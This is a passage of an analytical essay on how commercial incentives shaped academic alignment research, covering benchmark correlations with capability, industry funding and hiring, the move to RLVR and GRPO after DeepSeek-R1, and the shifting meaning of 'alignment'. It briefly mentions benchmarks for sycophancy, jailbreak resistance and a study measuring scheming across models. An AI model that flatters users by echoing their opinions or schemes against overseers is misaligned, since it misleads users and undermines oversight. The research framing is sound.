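Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 100 percent, and reversed rankings give −100 percent.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 likes the answers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors like the answers | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
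| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | The model shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The results for preference benchmarks hardly changed when Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with an estimate of the compute used in training. Some of the best base models, which had no chat training, outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company can raise its models' alignment scores without making them safer.

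Ren and colleagues note that ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Comparing the preference benchmarks with that figure makes them look slightly more like ability tests than they are, because a single test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. If the combined score captures 70.8 percent of the variation, a typical ability test correlates with it at roughly 84 percent. By this standard, MT-Bench is nearly an ability test, while Chatbot Arena also measures something noticeably different.

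The models ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test will separate models that far apart. The correlation could be much weaker among models of similar ability.

A more important objection for academic research is that a typical paper on a DPO variant starts every method from the same model, so its gains can't come from using a bigger one. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can solve the problem, but they doubt that people will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite image-recognition research, where later papers abandoned metrics that had controlled for ability. This is a fair warning about how companies advertise new models, but it is little help in judging whether a particular training method improves safety.

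Defenders of alignment research also argue that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals do not, so alignment would matter even if scores on today's benchmarks rise with ability. Ren and colleagues reply that current benchmarks don't capture such failures. If so, that is a flaw in the benchmarks and not necessarily in the research topic, but a researcher who judges success by MT-Bench couldn't tell whether their work addresses these failures.

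The paper also mentions the argument that "alignment" has come to mean alignment with business tasks such as summarizing, coding and editing copy. It lists this among "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against the field and bases its own case on the correlations instead. It does suggest that ordinary capability research gets labeled as safety research because a safety team wrote it, a company wants good publicity, or a researcher wants a grant.

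The tests that look best in this analysis may not be the best safety tests. WMDP gives a model a higher score for knowing less, so a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the study, helped create WMDP and ETHICS, one of the tests the study criticizes most. The newer *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also looked for common factors. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found a general alignment factor behind behaviors as different as honesty and scheming. This factor could reflect good training, general ability or both.

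### Why universities used these rankings

The rankings probably began because academics needed measurable targets, since university groups built Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval in 2023, about two years before investors put $100 million into Arena. Older tests with one correct answer worked badly for open-ended conversation, and students who couldn't afford human judges needed results to report. Researchers had trained models on HH-RLHF and tested them on MT-Bench largely because both were available, and Sun and colleagues later questioned whether this training should improve MT-Bench scores at all.

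Academic researchers chose almost the same target as chatbot companies. A higher score meant that users, or GPT-4 acting in their place, liked a model's answers more. Academics who raised these scores were working on a commercial problem, even if no company had paid them or asked for help. Some competed instead on resisting jailbreaks or avoiding sycophancy, which researchers could also measure, but preference scores had the advantage of letting readers compare a student's model with ChatGPT.

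Commercial goals therefore influenced academic research partly through tools that academics had built for their own reasons. The rankings probably strengthened this influence more than they created it, because InstructGPT had already made users' preferences the measure of success in 2022. To separate the two effects, we would need to know what the same researchers would have studied if an equally cheap and popular ranking had measured something companies didn't sell.

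## Company money, jobs and computing in university research

Companies can influence university research more directly than through rankings, by paying for it or hiring the people who do it. These links were already common when ChatGPT came out. At ACL, a leading language-processing conference held six months earlier, most students with papers had interned at a company or won a company scholarship.

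### Company ties before ChatGPT

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, picked an author at random from each paper at the 2022 ACL conference and looked for that person's CV and website. They found data on 681 people, though many CVs had gaps.

| Region | Faculty who had received company grants or awards | Students who had held company internships or scholarships |
|---|---|---|
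| United States | 72% | 81% |
| China | 69% | 75% |
| Europe | 38% | 65% |
| All | 66% | 74% |

These percentages count any tie at any point in a career, so a professor who won one small award ten years ago counts the same as one whose lab depends on company money. The data are also rough. When a second researcher rechecked 20 of the authors, they agreed with the first only 71 percent of the time on whether someone had done an internship, mostly because one had found information that the other missed.

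Acknowledgments give a much lower figure. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the funding statements of papers at ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent of papers credited a company, and 51 percent credited only public or non-profit funders. Both results can be true because a professor with one company grant may write dozens of papers without company money, and authors don't usually acknowledge old internships. Gnewuch and colleagues treat their figure for company funding as a lower bound.

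Both studies found that companies' presence grew well before ChatGPT. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Abdalla and colleagues also searched 78,187 language-processing papers for authors at the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, and found them on 5 percent of papers in 2017 and 14 percent in 2022. That list excludes OpenAI and Hugging Face, two of the most important companies for preference research.

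ChatGPT therefore didn't create the links between companies and universities, though it may have changed what companies wanted from people they already supported. Company money arrived before the papers on preference research, as we would expect if commercial demand caused the field's growth. But it also arrived before most other recent work on language models, so the timing is weak evidence that demand caused the growth of preference research in particular.

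### Who wrote the new papers

Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, covered the months just after ChatGPT's release. They searched the titles and abstracts of computer science and statistics preprints for terms such as "language model" and "BERT", and found 16,979 papers from January 2018 to early September 2023. They grouped the papers into 40 topics by how similar their abstracts were.

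"Human Feedback & Interaction" was one of the fastest-growing topics, rising from 0.7 percent of language-model papers before 2023 to 2.8 percent in 2023. The 2023 share was about 180 papers in a little over eight months, compared with about 70 in the previous five years. The topic includes some general research on how people interact with computers, so not all of these papers are about preferences.

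This is better evidence about 2023 than the conference counts, because preprints appear without the long delay of conference review. In the conference counts, safety papers grew only slightly faster than language-model papers that year. The share of preprints on the topic closest to preference research quadrupled within months of ChatGPT's release.

Academics wrote most of the additional language-model papers. The combined share from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3 percent before 2023 to 13 percent in 2023, while the number of academic papers for every industry paper rose from 2.3 to 3.3. Movva and colleagues suggest that companies were doing less basic research or had become more secretive. The ten institutions whose shares grew most were all universities in Asia. Their combined share rose from 9.1 to 16.4 percent, while that of the top ten American universities hardly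 changed.

In 2023, 49.5 percent of first authors on language-model papers had never co-authored a preprint on language processing, up from 41 percent in 2022. More than half of these newcomers had published in another field, often computer vision or machine learning, and the rest had no earlier preprints. Newcomers more often applied language models to problems in their own fields, while experienced authors worked more on improving and evaluating the models. The influx of newcomers therefore explains the growth of language-model research better than it explains the rise of preference methods.

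### Joint papers and internships

A company can influence a topic without writing most of the papers on it, most visibly through joint projects. Movva and colleagues found 2,084 papers with both company and university authors, or 55 percent of all papers with a company author. They compared how common each topic was in joint, company-only and university-only papers, relative to its frequency in the whole collection.

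The topics of joint papers resembled those of company-only papers much more than those of university-only papers. The rank correlation was 0.66 between joint and company-only papers, −0.87 between joint and university-only papers, and −0.92 between company-only and university-only papers.

The method partly explains the negative correlations. University-only papers are by far the largest group, so they largely determine the average to which Movva and colleagues compared each group. A topic that is unusually common in the two smaller groups will tend to look unusually rare in university-only papers. Even if joint and company-only papers had unrelated topics, each group would have a correlation of roughly −0.7 with university-only papers, assuming the two smaller groups were about the same size. The correlation of 0.66 between joint and company-only papers is more informative, because nothing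 in the method makes these two groups look alike.

Movva and colleagues point out that many joint papers come from internships, where the company's priorities may carry more weight. But companies also choose interns who already work on subjects that interest the company, which would produce the same correlation. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing students' topics before and after an internship, ideally alongside those of applicants whom the company narrowly rejected, but none of these studies does so.

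It is also unclear how much the result applies to preference research. Movva and colleagues name efficiency, translation and models that combine images with text as topics typical of both company and joint papers. They do not name human feedback among the topics that most distinguish companies from universities.

### Jobs and computing

The prospect of a company job can influence a student who has never taken company money. In 2004, 21 percent of new PhDs in AI from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. Students therefore have a good reason to learn methods that companies use. This influence would not appear in acknowledgments or author affiliations, and it may well be larger than that of grants.

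Companies also tend to hire people whose choices other researchers notice. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, the scholars most likely to move to industry are young, highly cited and from leading institutions. Their published research tends to become less novel and influential after the move, though this may be because companies stop them from publishing their best results.

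The DPO project relied on university, fellowship and public money. Two of its three joint first authors later joined AI companies, Eric Mitchell at OpenAI and Archit Sharma at Google DeepMind. Tracing company influence through funding alone would miss these jobs. But the moves came after the paper, and they don't show that either author chose the topic to get a job. Researchers who had developed a widely used method would have had such offers whatever their original motives.

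Computing is another resource that companies control. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that industry increasingly dominates AI research because it has the most computing power, data and skilled researchers, according to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. In comments that MIT Sloan published, Thompson said their research showed that costs were shutting academics out.

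Academics who could not afford pretraining could still publish on preference methods by using open models. The gap in computing therefore encouraged such research even when no company asked for it, and did not necessarily push academics toward whatever companies wanted.

Researchers who study a company's model through its API also depend on that company, because they can use only the functions it offers. Movva and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the decline of research on BERT-style models. Much of that research examined the models' internal workings, and outsiders can't examine those of private models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Free API credits make experiments on private models cheaper, but none of these studies measures how many papers depended on the credits.

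### Grants from companies, charities and governments

OpenAI has funded some academic alignment research directly. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. That December it announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for research on aligning systems more capable than people.

Neither program was mainly about making a chatbot's answers more popular. Companies can fund research that isn't closely tied to their current products, so a company-funded paper doesn't necessarily have commercial aims. The December announcement came after the submission deadline for the first major machine-learning conference of 2024, and any new work it paid for would have taken months, so it probably had little to do with that year's jump in safety papers.

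Governments have also started paying for alignment work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) mentions the £15 million Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute. The project dates from 2025, so it can't explain the earlier growth either.

The 2026 count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS shows more systematically who was involved. Its creators listed safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders, then searched for these names on the first pages and in the acknowledgments of the safety papers. A language model checked whether each match was a real affiliation or a passing mention. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to a name on the list, compared with 150 (16 percent) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

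Papers with a connection to the list therefore grew 30-fold, while papers without one grew from 4 to 804. The nine papers from 2019 are far too few to give a reliable percentage for that year. The 2026 percentage is more reliable, and it means that most of the growth in safety papers happened outside the listed organizations.

Some of the other 84 percent of the 2026 papers may also have had company or charity money. A university paper that acknowledges a company or public agency not on the list is counted with the papers that had no outside funding. The search also missed some affiliations, about 10 percent by its creators' estimate. If it had found them all, the share might be 17 or 18 percent instead of 16.

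The 16 percent figure doesn't measure company influence, because the list combines AI companies with charities and training programs. Across all years, Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Many of these papers had a lead author from another organization, which suggests that company researchers often joined or supervised outside projects. The count also leaves out preference papers that the classifier did not label as safety research, and company ties could be more common among those.

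Open Philanthropy was by far the most important charity, credited 120 times in safety papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. But that is only about 5 percent of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text. If safety researchers' ideas had spread mainly through dedicated funding, we would expect a much larger share. Charities also pay for salaries and fellowships that a paper may not mention, so 5 percent is too low an estimate of their influence. Still, most people who wrote safety papers seem to have done so without a grant from the best-known safety funders, either because ordinary research money was enough or because they had begun to describe their usual work as safety research.

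### When universities and companies choose the same topics

Shared research interests are weak evidence that companies influenced universities, because both were looking at the same new technology. InstructGPT's results were public, and chatbots clearly needed better ways to learn from feedback. It is more useful to examine where company and university priorities differ, and whether the differences match what companies have to gain.

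In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research at six American universities. They used keywords and OpenAI's models to identify 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. They split credit for each paper among institutions according to how many authors each had.

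Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on subjects that matter once people are using a system. The table shows some of their counts per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

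| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behavior | 4 | 4 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Some of these differences fit a commercial explanation. Customers notice invented facts and broken code, so companies have an obvious reason to study them, but less reason to publish work on how their products spread misinformation. The counts are small, however. The companies' rate of 16 papers per 1,000 on invented facts and coding errors is based on only 24 papers.

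Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems, since only 4 percent of company papers dealt with them. Only 6 percent of university papers did, so academics mostly neglected these risks too. Companies keep the most useful data to themselves, such as logs of how people use their systems. Without them, a university group may find it easier to publish on a training method than on the effects of a product. Companies could therefore influence what academics study by withholding data as well as by providing money.

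The study provides less evidence about why companies favored alignment. Its alignment category includes making a model more helpful to users and preventing it from seeking power, and companies could have very different motives for each. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk. Smart and colleagues quote a critic, Dai, who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". That may be true of many projects, but counting alignment papers can't show how many. The InstructGPT paper, probably the best example of work with both aims, appears to be missing from Strauss and colleagues' data.

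They also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and the six universities. This doesn't contradict Movva and colleagues, whose data on joint papers covered 280 academic and 41 industry institutions. The low co-authorship suggests that joint papers were not the main reason these universities worked on similar topics to the companies.

University rewards can also lead researchers to the same work. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) examined about 63,000 language-processing papers published between 2010 and 2026. Among researchers who began their careers with at least three first-author papers on the subject, the share publishing mostly at general machine-learning conferences rose from 5 percent in 2019 to 21 percent in 2024. By matching similar papers, Jurgens estimated that a paper at one of these conferences receives 75 to 118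 percent more citations than it would have at a language-processing conference. Matching can't remove every difference in quality, so the true advantage may be smaller. But a student who wants citations has a reason to write for the conferences that published InstructGPT, even with no interest in working for a company.

Jurgens found that the move by established researchers came more from changes in where they published than from changes in what they studied. Some of the rise in safety papers at machine-learning conferences may therefore have come from people presenting work on familiar subjects to a different audience, though Silva and Oduro's broader count suggests that this was not the main cause.

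Academic rewards still depend partly on companies. Movva and colleagues found that 30 of the 50 most cited language-model papers of 2023 (60 percent) had an industry author, compared with 27 percent of all language-model papers that year. Of the 23 highly cited papers that presented a new model, 19 had an industry author. An academic who followed the most cited work would often have built on a company's model or method, even without receiving money from that company.

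## The move to verifiable rewards after DeepSeek-R1

In 2023, universities got proof that a chatbot could sell and cheap tools for studying one at almost the same time, so the dates could not show whether commercial demand or the available tools drove the growth in research. The industry's next change in methods offers a somewhat better test. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a new kind of training was valuable but kept the method secret. Usable public versions followed two and four months later. Demand would be the better explanation if academics took up the training as soon as OpenAI had shown its value, and available tools would be if they waited until they could copy it.

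### How verifiable rewards and GRPO work

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a short program replaces the reward model. For a math problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a coding task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains how verifiable rewards change the research problem. The main difficulty in RLHF is inferring what people want from noisy and conflicting judgments. Automatic checks are often much less noisy, but a model may almost never solve a hard problem, so the difficulty becomes finding any successes to learn from.

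Most researchers combine RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, such as eight answers to a math problem, two of which are correct.

1. The program gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the mean reward is 0.25.
2. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. That gives (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one.
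4. Training makes the words of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

A correct answer has a larger advantage when fewer of the eight answers are correct. If only one were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. If all eight were correct or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

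To prevent large jumps, GRPO limits how much each word can contribute. In the objective that *PaperSearchQA* (2026) gives, the contribution is:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

Here A is the answer's advantage, and ρ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a word's contribution to the objective stops increasing once the word has become 20 percent more probable, if the answer is correct, or 20 percent less probable, if it is wrong. The full objective averages these contributions and subtracts the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF.

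PPO, the older algorithm, uses similar limits but also trains a second model, called a critic, to predict an answer's score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information over many steps, reports that GRPO is simpler and needs fewer updates. PPO is steadier on long, noisy tasks, and the final quality is often comparable.

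GRPO and RLVR are separate ideas. A researcher can use GRPO with a reward model trained on preferences, or run RLVR with PPO, so a count of papers that mention GRPO only approximates the number of papers on verifiable rewards.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in its February 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, a model for solving math problems. The paper still used a learned reward model to score answers.

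OpenAI announced o1 that September. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI reported that its performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math contest, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the model's parameters or the details of its training, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) still describes RLVR as the method people "assumed" was behind o1.

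Tülu 3, the project that named RLVR, followed in November. Its developers published the model's parameters, data and code. They trained it with instruction tuning, then DPO, and finally verifiable rewards, using PPO for the last stage. *Chart Specification* (2026) credits Tülu 3 with showing that simple correctness checks could replace a neural reward model.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 in math and coding. The company published the parameters and described the training method, GRPO with automatic checks, but kept its training data and code private. An experimental version called R1-Zero skipped instruction tuning, and its AIME score rose from 16 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning. The last stage of R1's training still used preferences, through reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

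| Date | Release | What academics gained |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | The GRPO algorithm |
| September 2024 | o1 | Proof of the value of reinforcement learning for reasoning, without the recipe |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | RLVR with open parameters, data and code |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open parameters and a recipe that had nearly matched o1 |

DeepSeek's papers led to many refinements of GRPO, according to *Train Less, Learn More* (2026). For example, Dr. GRPO corrects a bias in the objective, and DAPO handles groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Researchers had earlier developed variants of DPO in the same way.

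### Did preference research shrink?

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a shift. It used a language model to label 13,388 papers from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a feed in which users recommend and vote on new preprints. In mid-2024, about 25 percent of the feed's reinforcement learning papers had RLHF as a keyword, and by early 2025, about 65 percent had GRPO. Reinforcement learning became the feed's leading topic by mid-2025. RLHF and DPO both lost share among papers on large language models.

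These are shares, so they don't show whether the number of preference papers fell. For example, if RLHF had dropped from 25 to 5 percent of reinforcement learning papers while the total number of reinforcement learning papers grew fivefold, the number of RLHF papers would have stayed the same. The feed also covers only 2 to 3 percent of new preprints and includes work from companies.

Du and colleagues found that the median topic lost half its peak share within a month, while instruction tuning took seven months. This measure probably exaggerates how sharply topics rise and fall, because some had as few as 15 papers, and two or three extra papers in one month could look like a peak followed by a collapse.

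Conference papers show a much smaller change in reinforcement learning as a whole. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five conferences. They contrast the sudden rise of language models with the smooth growth of reinforcement learning, from about 138 papers in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew almost as quickly, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent. Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации*, a Russian newspaper article on ICLR, gives 95 reinforcement learning papers in 2023 (6.0 percent of accepted papers) and 424 in 2026 (7.9 percent).

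Research may have changed more than these figures show. Many reinforcement learning papers have always been about robotics and game-playing, so researchers could switch from RLHF to GRPO without changing the total number of papers. The 2025 conferences also came too early to show most of the response to R1. Researchers submitted to ICLR 2025 within weeks of o1's announcement and to ICML 2025 within days of R1's release. Of that year's three leading machine learning conferences, only NeurIPS gave them several months after R1 to prepare papers.

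PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) provides the best available figure for preference papers after the shift. It sorted 5,410 posters into overlapping categories. Of the 2,260 papers on large language models, 503 concerned alignment, RLHF or preference optimization, and 941 concerned reasoning or using more computation when answering. One person did the classification, and it doesn't include an earlier year for comparison.

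ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025. By a rough calculation, the number of papers in the alignment category fell by 2026 only if the category made up more than 13.6 percent of the 2025 conference, compared with 9.3 percent of the 2026 posters. So preference research could have lost almost a third of its share without any fall in the number of papers. There is good evidence that its share fell, at least in the Hugging Face feed, but not that the number of papers did.

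The three-conference project found 457 safety papers on alignment training in eight years, while the blog found 503 papers at one conference. The blog's category is broader, and some papers use "alignment" in unrelated senses, but the gap suggests that many preference papers were not counted as safety papers.

Two other sources often make stronger claims than their samples justify. *ACL 2025 → 2026 Research Topic Trend Analysis* compared 150 titles from each year. Titles about reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 12, and those about alignment or fairness fell from 13 to 9. The analysis calls this a "fundamental pivot", but changes this small could easily be chance, and the software may not have drawn the titles at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) counts 8 papers from 2024 and 109 from 2025 in its bibliography. A survey written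 in 2026 would favor recent work, but a difference this large probably reflects some real growth.

### Interest or available tools?

The release of R1 seems to explain the rapid adoption of GRPO by early 2025 better than the announcement of o1 does. Publishing the algorithm had not been enough for wide adoption, since GRPO had been public for almost a year by then. Tülu 3 had also provided an open version of RLVR two months before R1.

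Counting papers that mention GRPO is a poor way to detect interest after o1. Academics who wanted to reproduce o1 in the autumn of 2024 didn't know what OpenAI had done, so they would have tried other methods and used other keywords. *O1 Replication Journey*, published that October by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows that at least some of them started without a known method. Du and colleagues chart each keyword's share by month, but these figures can't show what prompted a paper, because one from February 2025 could have begun as a response to o1, Tülu 3 or R1.

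Besides changing the available tools, R1 brought the method far more attention by showing that it could nearly match OpenAI's best reasoning model. The effects of interest and tools can therefore be separated only in the months between o1 and R1. After January 2025 both increased together, as they had in 2023.

It seems that companies set the direction of research and open releases determined how many academics could follow. Researchers had little reason to prefer GRPO to many other algorithms until a company used it to build an excellent model. DeepSeek's success is evidence that industry influenced what academics studied, but not that companies asked universities to do this research or paid for it.

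Costs continued to fall after the shift. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that generating the sampled answers can still take most of the computing, and its method has a smaller model write some of them. In *PocketRL*, Du (2026) reports training a competitive 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR in less than eight hours on one consumer graphics card, for $4.71. That was less than 9 percent of the cost of training comparable models, which implies that those cost at least $52. By late 2026, most university groups could probably have afforded either preference training or RLVR on small models.

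### What academics found

Academics did more than refine the new method. Some of their best-known papers asked whether it worked in the way its users believed.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when k was very large. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

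A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving problem A on one attempt and a 2 percent chance of solving problem B. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt, so after 256 attempts the model will almost certainly have solved both. If training raises the chance for A to 90 percent but lowers the chance for B to zero, the average success rate on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent, but the model will never solve B, however many attempts it makes.

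For a user who wants one reliable answer, the trained model is clearly better. Whether it has gained a new ability is partly a question of definition, because a base model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem can't solve it in any practical sense. Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand for this reason.

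NVIDIA researchers replied with *ProRL* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed regardless of the number of attempts. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' result may depend on the length and variety of training rather than reflect a permanent limit of RLVR.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) divides a model's errors into four groups and measures how GRPO changes each.

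| Kind of error | Change after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Sampling less randomly would fix it | Falls |
| Taking the most common of several answers would fix it | Falls |
| The correct answer appears but is not the most common | Rises |
| The correct answer never appears | No change |

By this account, GRPO strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often, even when it's wrong. Fan traces this to the objective itself. If q(a) is the share of samples that give answer a, and a\* is the correct answer, the chance of being right on one attempt can be written as:

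q(a\*) = ½[ 2q(a\*) − Σ q(a)² ] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The part in brackets is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, and it rewards a model for spreading its answers according to how likely they are to be correct. The last sum measures only how concentrated the answers are, regardless of which is right. Fan therefore regards GRPO's usual goal as half an incentive to forecast well and half an incentive to be decisive. 机器之心's *你的模型越训越「不敢想」* (2026), a Chinese article on a University of Hong Kong paper at NeurIPS 2026, reports a similar complaint that GRPO, a standard post-training method, does little to extend what models can do.

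Another group of academics tested what would happen if the rewards were wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its improvement on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
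| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

The same false rewards usually did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. Qwen already often reasoned in computer code before this training, and although it could not run the code, answers that used it were more often correct. Training raised the share of answers that used code from 65 percent to more than 90 percent, even when the rewards carried no information. Random rewards could have this effect because GRPO limits how much each update can change a word's probability, and these limits tend to favor what the model already does often.

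A later paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), offered another explanation. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete the rest word for word, so the test was probably in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, and neither suggests that rewards are irrelevant in general.

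These results cast doubt on many papers from early 2025, because small RLVR experiments usually started from Qwen. A new reward that raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 20 points might have been no better than a random reward. Academics had chosen Qwen because it was open, small and good at math. The availability of free models therefore affected what researchers believed about RLVR, as well as how many of them could study it.

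### Who moved and what preference research remained

The counts don't track individual researchers, so it's unclear whether those who took up RLVR had previously worked on preferences. Many may have come from other parts of machine learning. A better study would track what everyone who published on RLHF or DPO in 2023 and 2024 wrote in 2025 and 2026, and compare them with newcomers.

The move was probably easier for researchers interested in post-training than for those who study what people value. Post-training researchers want a better model, and preference data is one means to that end. Tülu 3 combined preference data with verifiable rewards, and adding the new stage did not require a new research goal. RLVR solved a different problem from the one that researchers of human values work on, because a program that checks arithmetic can't replace the judgments they study.

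Even collections devoted to alignment now include both kinds of work. The Paper Notes collection *Alignment & RLHF* for ICLR 2026 has 42 summaries. About half concern learning from preferences, but at least five are about improving GRPO or similar algorithms for reasoning and agents, with no evident connection to human values. Most of the rest concern jailbreaks, refusals and other safety topics. The collection covers only some of the conference's papers, so these proportions may not hold for the whole conference.

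The preference papers cover several problems that automatic checks can't solve. Some adapt RLHF to individual users or try to represent different groups in proportion to their numbers. Others select better preference data, train reward models or repair weaknesses in DPO, and a few apply preference training to video and subtitle translation. Many of these papers continue the technical research of 2023 and 2024, so researchers who stayed with preferences weren't necessarily more concerned with values than those who left.

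The boundary between the two methods has also become less clear. Researchers increasingly score open-ended answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that another model applies. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is one example. Someone still has to decide which criteria matter, even though a rubric can make a subjective judgment look more like a pass-or-fail test.

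## How researchers' use of the word alignment changed

A decade ago, the few researchers who wrote about "AI alignment" mostly meant keeping control of machines more capable than people. Collections of alignment papers now include algorithms for solving math problems. Preference training connects the two uses, but the meaning had begun to broaden before ChatGPT.

### Definitions before ChatGPT

In language processing, "alignment" already had an unrelated meaning. Machine translation researchers used it to mean matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation, such as "house" with the French "maison".

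The idea of AI alignment is older than its name. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people should make sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that a helpful and safe autonomous system "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment". Researchers came to call this value alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when it appeared in work on advanced future systems. Other academics and companies adopted it over the next few years.

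Two definitions of alignment from 2018 differ over whether it concerns an AI's behavior or what the AI is trying to do. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Christiano called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment". Carroll found in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018) that the term had no generally accepted meaning, though Christiano's definition had gained some acceptance.

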